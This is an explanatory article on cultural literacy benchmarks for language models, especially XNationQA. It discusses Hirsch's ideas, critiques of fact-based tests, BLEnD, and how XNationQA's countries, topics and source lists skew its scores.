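# Cultural literacy benchmarks for language models: testing knowledge of national monuments, leaders, wars and parks

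## What a cultural literacy benchmark is

A cultural literacy benchmark is a fixed set of factual questions about one or more countries, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare language models (programs that learn from large bodies of text to produce text of their own). Cultural literacy means knowing the background facts and references that members of a community assume everyone shares, so the questions cover facts such as where a monument stands, when a leader was born or when a war broke out. Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues introduced one such benchmark, XNationQA, in *Do You Know About My Nation?*, which they presented in November 2025 at EMNLP, a large annual conference on language processing.

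One question in Tanwar and colleagues' benchmark is "Where can Wuyi Mountains National Park be found within China?" The model has to pick one of four places. The right answer is Fujian, a province on the south-east coast. The researchers draw the other three at random from the rest of the country's administrative areas, so the options might be Gansu, Fujian, Yunnan and Hebei. A model that picks Fujian earns a point, which the researchers treat as a small piece of evidence that it is culturally literate about China. Since a blind guess is right one time in four, the claim rests on the total over many such questions.

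### Hirsch and the knowledge that readers share

The idea of cultural literacy comes from a debate about American schools. E. D. Hirsch, a professor of English at the University of Virginia, set it out in a 1983 essay in *The American Scholar* and a 1987 best-seller, *Cultural Literacy: What Every American Needs to Know*. He started from ordinary conversation. In *The Essential Elements of Literacy*, Hirsch (1987) retells an experiment from Harvard Square in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which a researcher with a *Boston Globe* under his arm asked passers-by the way to Central Square. They took him for a local and answered in a few words, such as "First stop on the subway." The next day he said he was from out of town, and people gave him long directions about buying a token, choosing the right side of the station and looking for the sign on the wall.

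Hirsch argues that writers, like the passers-by, estimate what their readers already know and leave it out. A reader who lacks that knowledge may recognise every word and still miss the point, so how well a person reads varies from text to text, depending on what they know. He thought schools had gone wrong by teaching reading only as a skill, when they also needed to teach a body of information.

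Hirsch placed cultural literacy between what everybody knows, such as that Americans drive on the right, and what only specialists know. He thought it differs between nations, even those that share a language. An Australian who easily follows an American newspaper's weather page will stumble over its report on a federal appeals panel, and few Americans can say what "Waltzing Matilda" is about. He also thought this knowledge is vague, and that a vague memory is enough for reading. Educated Britons laughed at *1066 and All That*, a comic history that gets the facts of the school syllabus slightly wrong, though most could not have supplied the correct version.

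The book listed nearly 5,000 items that Hirsch believed literate Americans had in common. To check the list, he turned it into a multiple-choice test and mailed it to 600 lawyers, whom he assumed to be literate. *Hirsch Defends Cultural-Literacy List* (Olson, 1987) reports that more than 300 returned it, with an average score of 92 out of 100. Hirsch took this as confirmation, but the evidence is weak. Up to half of the lawyers never replied, perhaps including those who found the test hard, and without scores from weak readers for comparison, nobody could tell whether the items separate them from good readers. Still, the test was already much like later benchmarks, with set answer options and a score out of 100.

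### The wedding letters

Hirsch pointed to an experiment from the University of Illinois as evidence that this knowledge is national, and Tanwar and colleagues cite the same experiment. The paper reporting it, *A cross-cultural perspective on reading comprehension* (Steffensen, Jogdeo and Anderson), appeared as a technical report in 1978 and in a journal in 1979, where the second author's name is given as Joag-Dev. The experiment used two letters, one about an Indian wedding and one about an American wedding, and two groups of readers, Indians and Americans. By Hirsch's account, the letters were alike in length, word frequency, sentence length and number of statements, and the groups were alike in age, sex balance, education and social class.

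Each person read a letter, did a filler task to clear short-term memory, rewrote the letter as closely as possible to its original wording and order, and then did the same with the other letter. The researchers divided both texts into idea units (small separate statements) and counted how many each person recalled correctly. Steffensen (1981) summarises the results in *Register, Cohesion, and Cross-Cultural Reading Comprehension*. Both groups read the letter from their own culture faster and recalled significantly more of its idea units. They also added more details that were absent from the letter but true to the custom. With the foreign letter they made more errors that seriously distorted the story, either because they had no general picture of such an event or because they fitted it to a practice of their own. For example, the Indian letter mentions that the marriage "was arranged only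 a month ago". Steffensen suggests that an American reader would by default interpret this in terms of an American wedding, where "arranged" means something else.

The experiment is strong because both groups read both letters. Reynolds, Taylor and colleagues (1981) explain in *Cultural Schemata and Reading Comprehension* that earlier studies had usually given a single group one familiar text and one unfamiliar text. If American students remember less of an Apache tale than of a Grimm tale, the Apache tale may simply be harder. But if one letter had been harder in itself, both Indians and Americans would have done worse on it, and instead each group did better on a different letter.

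Steffensen and Colker (1982), in *The Effect of Cultural Knowledge on Memory and Language*, found the same crossover when fifteen Aboriginal women in Australia's Northern Territory and fifteen American women in Illinois listened to two stories about illness and its treatment, one Aboriginal and one Western. Across all thirty women, however, recall was higher for the Western story, at about 20 idea units against 16. Steffensen and Colker attributed this to the Aboriginal women knowing far more about Western medicine than the American women knew about Aboriginal medicine.

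This required knowledge of how a wedding or a cure usually goes, not memory of dates. Hirsch himself extended the idea to names and years, and whether such facts can represent a culture is still disputed. Cultural differences also exist within countries. Reynolds and colleagues gave 186 American eighth-graders a letter about an exchange of joking insults in a lunch queue, a verbal game most common among black adolescents. Black pupils more often read it as banter and white pupils as a fight, although many black pupils also saw a fight.

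### What educators objected to

That finding bears on the most prominent complaint about Hirsch's list, that its shared culture belonged to only some Americans. In Rethinking Schools' *What Should Kids Learn?*, a fifth-grade teacher went through Hirsch's later dictionary of cultural literacy for children. Apart from literary terms, its literature section had 177 entries, of which 166 (94%) were European or American in origin. Four referred to African Americans. All 80 entries on mythology were European. These counts come from the children's dictionary, not the 1987 list, so they are a criticism of how Hirsch selected entries more than of the list itself. The teacher also found a subtler slant in a book for fourth-graders, which credited two missionaries with discovering Mount Kilimanjaro in 1848 while reporting the name that local people already had for it.

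Hirsch replied that literate culture belongs to no class or race. He wrote that everyone has a first culture from family, region or neighbourhood, and that the national culture should be everyone's second. He argued that middle-class children pick it up from the literate people around them, while poorer children depend on school, so a school that withholds it in the name of progress helps to keep them poor. The teacher in Rethinking Schools shares the concern for equal access but rejects the remedy. Hirsch's reply is stronger on access than on selection. Even if every child should know what lawyers know, that knowledge is not necessarily a fair picture of the country.

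McLaren (1988), in *Culture or Canon?*, objected that Hirsch was prescribing what present and future students should know, though Hirsch claimed only to describe what literate people know. McLaren also argued that a nationally endorsed canon amounted to constructing a national identity. Critics who shared this view asked who has the power to define what counts as knowledge. Hirsch answered, borrowing from the sociologist Orlando Patterson, that mainstream culture constantly takes in new elements and expels old ones. He did revise his lists after criticism. He added that schools already worked from lists, but poor ones that nobody had examined. He listed the authors and skills lessons in three popular school readers under the joking title "What Every American Does Not Need To Know", and complained that Shakespeare and the Greek myths were missing from all three.

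The remaining criticism was that a list teaches facts without understanding. The Rethinking Schools teacher argued that a class could cover so much material only superficially. Pupils would know who wrote *Robinson Crusoe*, and when, without asking why Defoe called people savages. The teacher also predicted new standardised tests that would be just as shallow. Hirsch partly agreed, since his theory holds that newspaper readers need only shallow familiarity. His reply answers the criticism for newspaper reading, but not for anyone who wants a high score to show understanding.

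### From readers to language models

Tanwar and colleagues followed Hirsch's 1983 essay in defining cultural literacy as a body of cultural knowledge that a community shares and that efficient communication depends on. They emphasized Hirsch's word "translinguistic", meaning that the knowledge keeps its meaning in any language. For example, the American Revolutionary War began in 1775 whether the fact is stated in Hindi or English. This property mattered little to Hirsch, who was writing about schools in one country, but it is central for a multilingual model, because a model that holds a fact should be able to give it in any language it works in.

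Older question sets could not test this properly, because a model could do well on them in Hindi while knowing almost nothing about India. Researchers had often made these sets by translating English ones, which is cheap and yields the same questions in every language, but also carries over the interests of the people behind the English originals. MKQA, a popular set from 2021, consists of 10,000 questions translated from a Google collection. Tanwar and colleagues found questions in it about the American television shows *Modern Family* and *Rick and Morty*, but none about Bollywood. Faisal and colleagues had shown, also in 2021, that several supposedly multilingual sets leaned towards American subjects much as English-only sets did.

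XNationQA instead starts from nine countries: Japan, India, China, Germany, Spain, Russia, Mexico, the United States and the United Kingdom. For each, it asks about the start years of wars, the birth years of leaders, and the locations of national parks and of monuments, meaning UNESCO World Heritage sites. The questions were still written in English and then translated by software into Hindi, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Russian and German, so XNationQA differs from MKQA in its choice of facts. In 2023, Keleg and Magdy had already tested models in four languages on facts from Wikidata, a public database. But their method included only entities with a label in all four languages, and Tanwar and colleagues point out that it therefore missed places such as the Mahatma Gandhi Marine National Park in India. BLEnD, from 2024, collects everyday knowledge from native speakers, while CaLMQA, from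 the same year, requires long written answers that people have to mark by hand, at some expense. For XNationQA, Tanwar and colleagues chose well-documented facts and multiple-choice questions so that a computer could mark the answers.

XNationQA requires more precise knowledge of dates than Hirsch had in mind. He was alarmed by early survey results suggesting that two-thirds of American 17-year-olds could not place the Civil War between 1850 and 1900. An XNationQA question about a war offers the right year alongside wrong ones only five to ten years away.

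### The parts of the test

A question's entity is the single monument, park, leader or war it is about, which in the opening example is Wuyi Mountains National Park. The answer key is the answer that the benchmark counts as correct for each question, here Fujian. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the point. The wrong options strongly affect a question's difficulty. A model that knows only roughly that the park is in the south-east can pick Fujian over Gansu, Yunnan and Hebei, but not over neighbouring provinces.

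A template is a question with a blank into which each entity's name goes. Tanwar and colleagues wrote four for every topic and country, because a model's answer can change when nothing but the phrasing does. "Where in China is ___ located?" is another of the four for Chinese parks and monuments. The size of the benchmark follows by multiplication:

1,760 entities × 4 wordings × 7 languages = 49,280 questions

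Each language thus has 7,040 questions, but they cover only 1,760 separate facts, an average of about 196 per country. Rephrasing or translating a question shows how consistent a model's knowledge is without adding new facts about the country.

Chance level is the score expected from guessing, which is 25% with four options, and every result has to be read against it. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 60% then corresponds to knowing about 47% of the answers, and a score of 30% to knowing about 7%. The eight models that Tanwar and colleagues compared averaged between 30% and 72%, so the weakest did barely better than guessing. The formula is a simplification, because a model that doesn't know an answer may still be able to rule out one or two options, which improves its odds of guessing correctly.

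Validity is how far the evidence supports the meaning that people give to a test score. It depends on how the score is used, so the same questions can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Hirsch's 92 out of 100 is decent evidence that the lawyers who replied knew the items on his list, but much weaker evidence that knowing such items is what makes a person literate. With XNationQA, the reasoning goes from picking Fujian to knowing where the park is, then to knowing China's parks, monuments, leaders and wars in general, and finally to knowing what people in China take for granted. Each step needs its own evidence, and the last step is by far the largest.

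## Deciding what the test should show

A benchmark designer has to decide what a high score will show before writing any questions. Saying that a model "knows China" could mean that it recalls public facts about the country, knows how people there live from day to day, agrees with their values, or can adapt its answers to a Chinese person who asks for help. Researchers have published tests of all four as tests of culture, and a model can pass any one of them while failing the others.

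### Four things that pass for cultural knowledge

XNationQA tests knowledge of public facts. One of its questions is "When was German leader Olaf Scholz born?" The answer, 1958, is the same whoever asks, and a model can learn it from an encyclopaedia without having read anything about how Germans live.

Knowledge of everyday life is harder to come by, because few people write it down. In *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) ask "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?", replacing "your country" with the name of a different country each time. Several answers may be right, and only people who live there can settle which. Every national park in China appears on some official list, but Myung and colleagues point out that the usual training texts cover what people typically keep in their back yards for only a few regions, such as North America. A model can therefore know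 a country's parks without knowing what its children eat. People often have the opposite gap. A parent in Fujian knows what children eat at nursery but may have no idea when a president was born.

Tests of values have no correct answers. A typical item, taken from international social science surveys, is to rate how justifiable abortion is on a scale from 1 to 10. The researcher compares the model's rating with the ratings of a real population. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025), for instance, compares models with the share of people who took the affirmative side of each question in surveys covering 92 countries. A model may correctly report that most people in a country oppose abortion while its own rating is at the other end of the scale. Agreement doesn't show knowledge either, since a model that rates everything near the middle will match some population by luck.

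Ratings of this kind are also unstable. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten such questions to twelve models. They reworded the instructions in 30 ways, and repeated one wording ten times to see how much the answers varied by chance. For each model and question they then computed a ratio, measuring each kind of variation as a standard deviation:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation across repeats + variation across wordings) / variation across models

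A ratio above 1 means that a model's own variation is larger than the differences between models. That happened in 49 of 117 cases (42%). The ratio would also be high if the models held similar views, so a high ratio doesn't prove that they lack stable ones. It does make it risky to place any single model near a particular country. Changing the tone of the instructions moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units on a standard map of world values, about as far as some real countries are from each other.

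The question "When does the tax year end?" tests adaptation because it leaves out the country. The answer is normally 31 December for an American taxpayer and 5 April for a British one. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) gave 32 models 44 such questions in 12 languages, so that the language was the only clue to where the user lived. In the eleven languages other than English, 50% of replies contained the American answer. Some local answers match the American one (the drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States), and the researchers put the expected overlap at 26%. The other 24 points measure the bias towards American answers. This bias is milder than it sounds, because the model added an American answer to a correct local one in 17.5% of replies and replaced the local answer in only 6.5%.

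Models often fail to use facts they have learned. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. It answered orange, though pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green. XNationQA cannot detect this failure because its questions always name the country.

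In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) tested separately whether models have a fact and whether they use it in the same conversation. An imaginary user drops hints, such as having bought a thermometer from the French shop Fnac, and then asks what temperature a picture shows. The answer should be 40 °C for a French user and 104 °F for an American. When asked directly, the models could name the user's country about 80% of the time after one hint and almost always after two, but they still often answered in the wrong unit. The larger models closed this gap when instructed to work out the user's country before answering, so they had been missing the step of applying the country to their answer.

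A model that expresses a culture's values doesn't necessarily adapt its behavior to that culture either. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) points out that a model might endorse strict hierarchy in a questionnaire and still write a blunt workplace email.

AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) divide the subject differently. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, they sort 20 benchmarks by whether each treats culture as knowledge, as preference, as dynamics (how people act out their culture in a given situation) or as bias (the stereotypes that a model repeats). They list BLEnD under both knowledge and dynamics. They put public facts and everyday life together under knowledge, but keeping these two apart is more useful for someone building a test, because they need different sources and different people to settle the answers.

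### BLEnD: asking people how they live

Myung and colleagues covered 16 countries and regions in 13 languages, including North Korea, West Java in Indonesia and Assam in India. At least two native speakers from each place wrote 10 to 15 questions on each of six topics: food, sports, family, education, holidays and leisure, and working life. The team then removed duplicates and any question that made sense for only one country, including questions with a proper name from a single country. That left 500 templates for use everywhere. Native speakers translated these into the local language for every place except the United States and Britain. Together, the English and translated versions made 15,000 short-answer questions.

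Every question in XNationQA names something that belongs to one nation. BLEnD's filter does the opposite, excluding such names so that each question means the same thing in every country.

The team recruited five people to answer each question, all native speakers who had spent more than half their lives in the place (a rule the team had to relax for North Korea). Each person could give up to three answers or say that they didn't know. On average, the most popular answer to a question got 3.16 votes out of five, or 63%. That much disagreement is normal for a question about snacks, since families in one country eat different things, but it would point to a faulty answer key for a question about where a park is. The team accepted a model's reply if it matched any of the human answers, so the marking is more lenient where the five people disagreed.

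The 16 models the researchers tested averaged 79% on questions about the United States in English and 12% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. Scores for Spain (69%), Iran (51%), North Korea (42%) and northern Nigeria (21%), each in the local language, fell in between. Language explains some of this drop, since the models did better in English on questions about places whose languages have little text online, such as Ethiopia. It explains less of the difference between the two Koreas, where GPT-4 scored 32 points lower on the North than on the South. Vocabulary may still have contributed, since nearly a fifth of the faulty North Korean answers that the researchers examined by hand used words found only in the South.

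GPT-4's mistakes also show how it can substitute a public fact for knowledge of daily life. When the researchers asked about food in West Java, it often answered "seblak", one of the region's most famous dishes, whatever the occasion. Knowing that seblak comes from West Java would earn a point in a test of public facts, but it doesn't tell anyone what people there eat at a birthday or give to small children. Of the wrong answers about Ethiopia that the team checked, 48% were stereotypes.

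BLEnD also has weaknesses. Five people are too few to represent a country, and Myung and colleagues say that some groups of five came from a single locality. Most of the language experts involved were academics fluent in English. A high score therefore means that a model agrees with what a few people say is usual, though this is still much closer to daily life than a list of parks.

### "Culture is Not Trivia"

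Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, argue that collecting facts of any kind cannot by itself make a model culturally competent. Their first premise is that culture is a process, something people do with one another, rather than a stock of things they know. They take this from the linguists Mary Bucholtz and Kira Hall, who hold that identity emerges through interaction. One of their examples is an exchange between two Latina pupils from rival gangs at an American high school. Lupe asks Patricia in Spanish what she is looking at, and Patricia tells Lupe not to speak Spanish to her because Lupe's Spanish isn't good enough. Neither girl states a fact about Mexican culture, but both treat good Spanish as proof of being properly Mexican, and their quarrel helps maintain that standard.

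Such links between a way of behaving and a kind of person can last after the conditions that produced them have changed. People still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers as unpretentious, hospitable and fond of sport. That image came from the city's immigrant working class, though many residents now work in hospitals and universities.

The second premise is that nationality is a coarse way to group people. People belong to several groups at once, and which one matters depends on the situation. Saying "pop" for a fizzy drink marks someone as a Midwesterner, not just an American, and the group that mattered between Lupe and Patricia was narrower still.

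Zhou and colleagues conclude from these two premises that fixed lists of facts about countries miss both the process and the groups within the nation, because a list records only one moment at one level. They add that researchers who mine online discussions for facts of the form "in this group, people believe that" mainly collect stereotypes. Such discussions show how the writers see a group, which may differ from how its members live.

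To show that these problems are widespread, Zhou and colleagues reviewed the limitations acknowledged in 57 papers on language models and culture published from 2022 to 2024. Of these papers, 40% acknowledged covering only a few cultures, 28% acknowledged that their categories were too coarse to show differences within a group, and 12% acknowledged that their data were static. Also, 36% of the papers used nationality to define the boundaries between cultures. The counts of acknowledged limitations probably understate the problems. Zhou and colleagues describe most benchmarks as static, for example, but only 12% of the papers acknowledged this. They present the survey as an illustration, not a full census.

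They propose calling the goal localization. Software companies have long adapted their products to particular markets without claiming to understand the cultures involved. A developer with this goal has to name the application and its users. A recipe app might need to suggest local substitutes for an ingredient. For a health chatbot, it might be most useful to group users by how much they know about medicine, not by nationality. The developer then tests whether the product works for those people.

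This criticism applies only partly to XNationQA. The first premise undermines the label more than the questions. The Wuyi Mountains are in Fujian regardless of how people negotiate their identities, but the places and leaders a nation cares about do change, and a fixed list cannot reflect that. The second premise is weaker here than against most benchmarks because nations produce these facts. Governments designate national parks, and a head of state leads a state. Nationality is still a poor guide to who knows the facts, since a Catalan and an Andalusian may grow up with different heroes. AlKhamissi and colleagues, who also object to treating nations as cultures, accept that the nation can be useful as one layer among several. The charge of collecting stereotypes does not apply to XNationQA, because its facts come from reference lists rather than claims about what a people is like. The objection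 to reading the total score as a measure of a culture remains strong.

Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Culture is Everywhere*, extend the criticism to tests that nobody calls cultural. In Korea, for example, an email to a superior at work often begins with a remark about the season or the weather, which a test of email writing designed around English habits could easily count as padding. They accept that knowing cultural facts is important but object to treating it as the whole of the subject.

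### The case for testing facts

The reply to these critics is mainly practical. Anyone can check that Scholz was born in 1958 without recruiting a panel of Germans. XNationQA uses the same kinds of question for every country, so results can be compared between nations. Its answers are also very easy to mark. BLEnD's short answers were harder, and Myung and colleagues acknowledge their system sometimes rejected correct ones because it could not allow for every variation in wording.

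The critics don't have a replacement ready either. Zhou and colleagues themselves say that large gaps in theory and method remain between their account of culture and any working system. Localization is easier to put into practice, but a test built for one recipe app is of little use for comparing models on nine countries. Facts are also still worth testing, because models get them wrong. In *MSQA* (2026), a set of factual questions sourced natively in several languages, models often lacked the cultural knowledge and reported high certainty even in their wrong answers.

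Tanwar and colleagues also claim less than a phrase like "cultural literacy" might suggest. They describe the recall of documented facts as only a "proxy" for it, and say that they don't attempt to capture the full richness of any culture. The proxy is useful only if models that recall more of these dates and places also know more of what a community takes for granted. Testing this requires evidence from people and from other benchmarks, but some of the questions make the connection more plausible than others.

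### Birth years and war dates

Hirsch's point about what writers leave unsaid can be used to judge a single question. A German newspaper can mention Scholz without explaining that he was chancellor, that he is a Social Democrat or that he came after Angela Merkel. If his birth year matters to the story, the journalist will print it, or his age, because readers don't know it. By this standard, cultural literacy includes what Scholz did in office but not the year he was born. Even where a nation celebrates a leader's birthday, the year is seldom common knowledge. Americans associate Washington's Birthday, a federal holiday, with a day in February rather than with 1732.

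Citizens often know roughly how old a leader is, but that rarely helps when the wrong options are so close to the truth. Someone who could describe Scholz's whole career might fail the question, while a model that had only memorized a table of birth dates would pass.

Counting the leaders questions, which ask for birth years, can change a model's average score. In Tanwar and colleagues' results, GPT-4 scored 90% on monuments, 85% on parks, 65% on wars and 55% on leaders, averaged over the seven languages. Its plain average across the four topics is 74%, or 80% without leaders. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, did about as well on leaders as on the other topics, so its average is 60% either way. Dropping the leaders questions would widen GPT-4's lead from 14 points to 20.

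The proxy is easier to defend for war dates, because some years are themselves cultural references. Spaniards speak of the "disaster of '98", when Spain lost a war against the United States and with it Cuba, Puerto Rico and the Philippines. A group of writers, the Generation of '98, takes its name from the same year. A reader who doesn't recognise the year will miss the allusion. In other cases the famous year is not the one in which the war began. XNationQA's answer for the American Revolutionary War is 1775, but Americans celebrate 1776, when Congress declared independence. This confusion doesn't affect the result, since the nearest wrong option is at least five years away and anyone who thinks "1776" will still choose 1775.

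Knowing when an event happened is different from knowing what it means. To follow a political speech that invokes the Revolution, a listener needs to know that the colonies broke away from Britain and what they said they were fighting for, but not the year the shooting started. A question about meaning might be: "A Spanish columnist calls an election defeat 'our '98'. What does the columnist mean?" The right option would be something like a humiliation that forces people to rethink who they are. Such questions are closer to what Hirsch had in mind, but they are harder to write. The writer has to know Spain well, Spaniards may dispute the answer, and not all of the other eight countries have an obvious equivalent.

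There is evidence that models can recognise a correct answer far more often than they can explain it. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested models on the Igbo people of Nigeria. The older Google model Gemini 2.0 Flash got 97.2% of the multiple-choice questions right but gave fully correct explanations only 26.0% of the time. No other model exceeded 4.5% on explanations. Part of the gap comes from the marking, since an explanation has to be right throughout, while a multiple-choice answer only has to look familiar. But marking alone is unlikely to explain a 71-point drop, and weak Igbo doesn't explain it either, because most models did no better in English.

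Questions about leaders can come closer to testing meaning and still be easy to mark. "Which chancellor followed Angela Merkel?" has one answer, and Wikidata records who held an office and when. A program could use those records to write such questions for all nine countries, and they would cover facts that newspapers assume their readers know.

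## Choosing the countries, topics and source lists

The choice of countries, topics and source lists for a test of public facts determines, before anyone writes a question, how much each country counts towards the final score. In XNationQA, these choices led to more than three times as many facts about Spain's wars as about China across all topics.

### From languages to countries

Tanwar and colleagues chose languages first, starting with the three most widely spoken, and took one country for each: Mandarin (China), Spanish (Spain) and English (the United States). They then added Hindi (India) and Russian (Russia) for diversity, and German (Germany) and Japanese (Japan) as languages similar to ones they already had. Finally, they added Mexico and the United Kingdom to widen the range of cultures.

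The researchers acknowledge that XNationQA left out Africa and South America, and attribute this to choosing nations by widely spoken languages. But English is the official language of Nigeria and most South American countries speak Spanish, so XNationQA could have covered Nigeria, Colombia and Peru without adding a language. They are missing because the procedure took one country per language and then gave its two remaining places to Mexico and the United Kingdom.

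The omission matters because the countries left out tend to be the ones that models mention less often. In *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2026) gave two models vague requests, such as what dishes to recommend to a friend who is a chef, and counted how often the answers included something from each of 29 countries. The 29 included all of XNationQA's nine countries except the United Kingdom. On average, those eight appeared in 31% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, and the other 21 countries in 13%. The five African countries averaged 7%. GPT-4o showed a smaller gap, 32% against 18%. A model may know plenty about a country that it doesn't bring up unprompted, so these figures measure how often models mention a country more than how much they know about it. BLEnD's low scores for Ethiopia suggest that models' knowledge is limited too.

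### How many facts each country got

Tanwar and colleagues took the entities for all four topics from lists on English Wikipedia. They looked up the answers in Wikidata and filled in an answer by hand when an entity had no suitable entry there.

They report scores as percentages, and it is possible to work back from these to the number of entities. GPT-4 answered one question per entity in each language, so its 62.33% on leaders in English means 187 right out of 300. The same reasoning gives 706 wars, 473 parks and 281 monuments, and the four numbers add up to exactly 1,760. It also works for single countries. GPT-4's score on British parks, across all seven languages, was 98.10%, or 103 out of 105, which means 15 parks asked about seven times each. The other models' scores have to fit the same count, and the countries have to add up to the topic totals. The counts that satisfy all of this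 are:

| Country | Wars | Parks | Leaders | Monuments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 87 | 216 | 14 | 42 | 359 |
| Spain | 255 | 16 | 17 | 21 | 309 |
| United States | 74 | 62 | 45 | 24 | 205 |
| Mexico | 46 | 64 | 64 | 26 | 200 |
| United Kingdom | 98 | 15 | 36 | 32 | 181 |
| Japan | 43 | 34 | 61 | 20 | 158 |
| Russia | 63 | 46 | 21 | 22 | 152 |
| Germany | 29 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 119 |
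| China | 11 | 5 | 12 | 49 | 77 |
| All | 706 | 473 | 300 | 281 | 1,760 |

These inferred totals match the share of entities that Tanwar and colleagues report for each country, from 4.4% for China to 20.4% for India.

The test is balanced across languages, since every question exists in all seven, but not across topics, since wars make up 40% of the entities and monuments 16%. Tanwar and colleagues describe it as balanced across both. The mixture of topics also differs by country: wars account for 83% of the Spanish facts, parks for 60% of the Indian ones and monuments for 64% of the Chinese ones. The researchers acknowledge in their limitations that the number of entities naturally varies between nations, but the difference between India and China is large, at nearly fivefold.

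The count of 216 parks for India is also suspicious, because the country has only a little over a hundred national parks. The list must contain either repeats or places with some other status. Each park may be listed twice, since 216 is exactly twice 108. If so, XNationQA has about 1,650 separate facts, not 1,760.

The uneven number of entities per country affects the scores. Tanwar and colleagues describe their topic scores as averages over the nine countries, but the published figures match a pooled score, in which every entity counts equally. GPT-4 scored 65% on wars, but more than a third of the wars are Spanish, and it got only 59% of those right. Its score would be 70% if each country counted equally. The country average is easy to report alongside the pooled score, but it would give China's five parks as much weight as India's 216, and a single park would make up a fifth of China's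 result.

### World Heritage Sites as monuments

XNationQA uses World Heritage Sites as its monuments, though some of these sites are not monuments. According to the Austrian Commission for UNESCO's *The World Heritage List*, the list has 1,273 sites in 173 countries, with 991 cultural sites, 240 natural and 42 mixed. Yellowstone and the Grand Canyon are both World Heritage Sites and national parks, so the same place can qualify for two of XNationQA's four topics.

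A site joins UNESCO's World Heritage List only if its own government nominates it. Nominations are slow and expensive to prepare, which puts poorer countries at a disadvantage, and governments may seek a listing for reasons such as tourism. The list therefore reflects what governments chose to nominate and could afford to. The Star (2024), a Malaysian newspaper, reported that Europe and North America had 490 cultural sites, Asia and the Pacific 211, Latin America and the Caribbean 103, and Africa 61, although Europe and North America together have about the same land area as Africa. This comparison exaggerates the gap a little, because UNESCO counts Egypt and other North African countries with the Arab states, but the gap is still very large. After UNESCO's July 2025 session, Africa had 112 of the 1,248 sites of all kinds, or 9%, according to figures in ArchDaily's *UNESCO Adds 26 New World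 Heritage Sites*.

UNESCO has been adding African sites to its World Heritage List. The 25 sites it added in July 2026 include the first for Comoros, São Tomé and Príncipe, and South Sudan, according to UN News' *Mount Olympus and D-Day beaches among new World Heritage Sites* (2026). Still, a designer who used XNationQA's method for South Sudan would have almost no monuments to ask about.

UNESCO also removes sites from the World Heritage List. It removed Dresden's Elbe Valley in 2009, because the city was building a bridge there, and Liverpool's waterfront in 2021, after new development on the docks. Both are in countries that XNationQA covers, so a benchmark has to give the date of the list it uses.

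XNationQA includes 21 monuments for Spain, although UNESCO lists about fifty Spanish sites. Its lists for China, Germany and India are much closer to complete. The published procedure does not explain why the other Spanish sites are missing. Some of Spain's sites span several provinces, which makes them awkward for a question with one right location, but so do some of China's.

Designers could instead choose monuments from national registers. India's archaeological authority protects several thousand monuments, many of which Indians know well and foreigners don't. Using such a register would reduce the influence of international fame, which suits a test of shared national knowledge. But the lists would be harder to compare across countries, because each country sets its own rules for what to protect. Designers would also need a way to pick a few dozen monuments from thousands. They could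 ask people in each country which ones they recognise, or take the sites that appear in school textbooks.

### What counts as a park or a war

Tanwar and colleagues define national parks as nationally designated protected wilderness areas, but governments use the label for different things. Yellowstone is mostly uninhabited federal land. The British parks contain farms, villages and market towns, and much of their land is private, so few would count as wilderness. China designated its first five national parks, including the Wuyi Mountains, only in 2021. These are the only Chinese parks in XNationQA, although China had already protected large areas as nature reserves for decades. The difference between the 5 Chinese parks and 64 Mexican parks in XNationQA is therefore mostly due to legal labels.

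The influence of Wikipedia's editors is clearer in the lists of wars, because no authority certifies what counts as a war. Editors have to decide how far back a country's history goes and whether to include revolts and colonial expeditions. XNationQA has 255 wars for Spain but only 11 for China, although Chinese chronicles record wars over some three thousand years. The Chinese count is consistent with a list that begins with the People's Republic in 1949.

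The Chinese and Spanish war lists are very different tests. The wars on China's list are probably recent and well documented, while Spain's list of 255 has to include conflicts that few Spaniards have heard of. GPT-4's scores of 94% on the Chinese wars and 59% on the Spanish ones therefore don't show that it knows Chinese history better. List length doesn't fully explain the scores, though, since GPT-4 scored 31% on 63 Russian wars and 77% on 98 British ones.

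Organising wars by country also causes repetition. The Second World War belongs on the list of every country in XNationQA except Spain, which stayed neutral, and the Spanish-American War belongs on two lists. A model could therefore score several times for knowing the same fact. A designer can avoid this by keeping one copy of each repeated question, or by asking about each country's own part in the war, which is usually what people there remember.

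Wikidata's coverage is also uneven across countries and subjects. Stepanyan and colleagues, who collected data from it for all 29 countries, found that it had gaps for many non-Western countries and that its English data was the fullest for every country. Landmarks and historical events made up about 90% of what they collected, while food and clothing were sparse. XNationQA's four topics are well covered, which is why its method works for nine large countries with so little manual effort. The method would take more work for a small country, and far more for topics closer to daily life.

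Researchers can look up a missing detail by hand, such as the location of an Indian park that Wikidata lacks, but they won't look for a park that was never on the English Wikipedia list. Tanwar and colleagues had language experts check the translations, one for each of the six languages, but they describe no check of the lists by people from the nine countries. If a history teacher from each country had briefly reviewed the lists, they would probably have caught the doubled number of Indian parks and might have questioned the 11 Chinese wars.

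### Leaders who are not heads of state

The paper defines leaders as heads of state but gives Olaf Scholz as its example. Scholz was Germany's chancellor, and therefore its head of government. The head of state at the time was the federal president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, whom far fewer people outside Germany could name.

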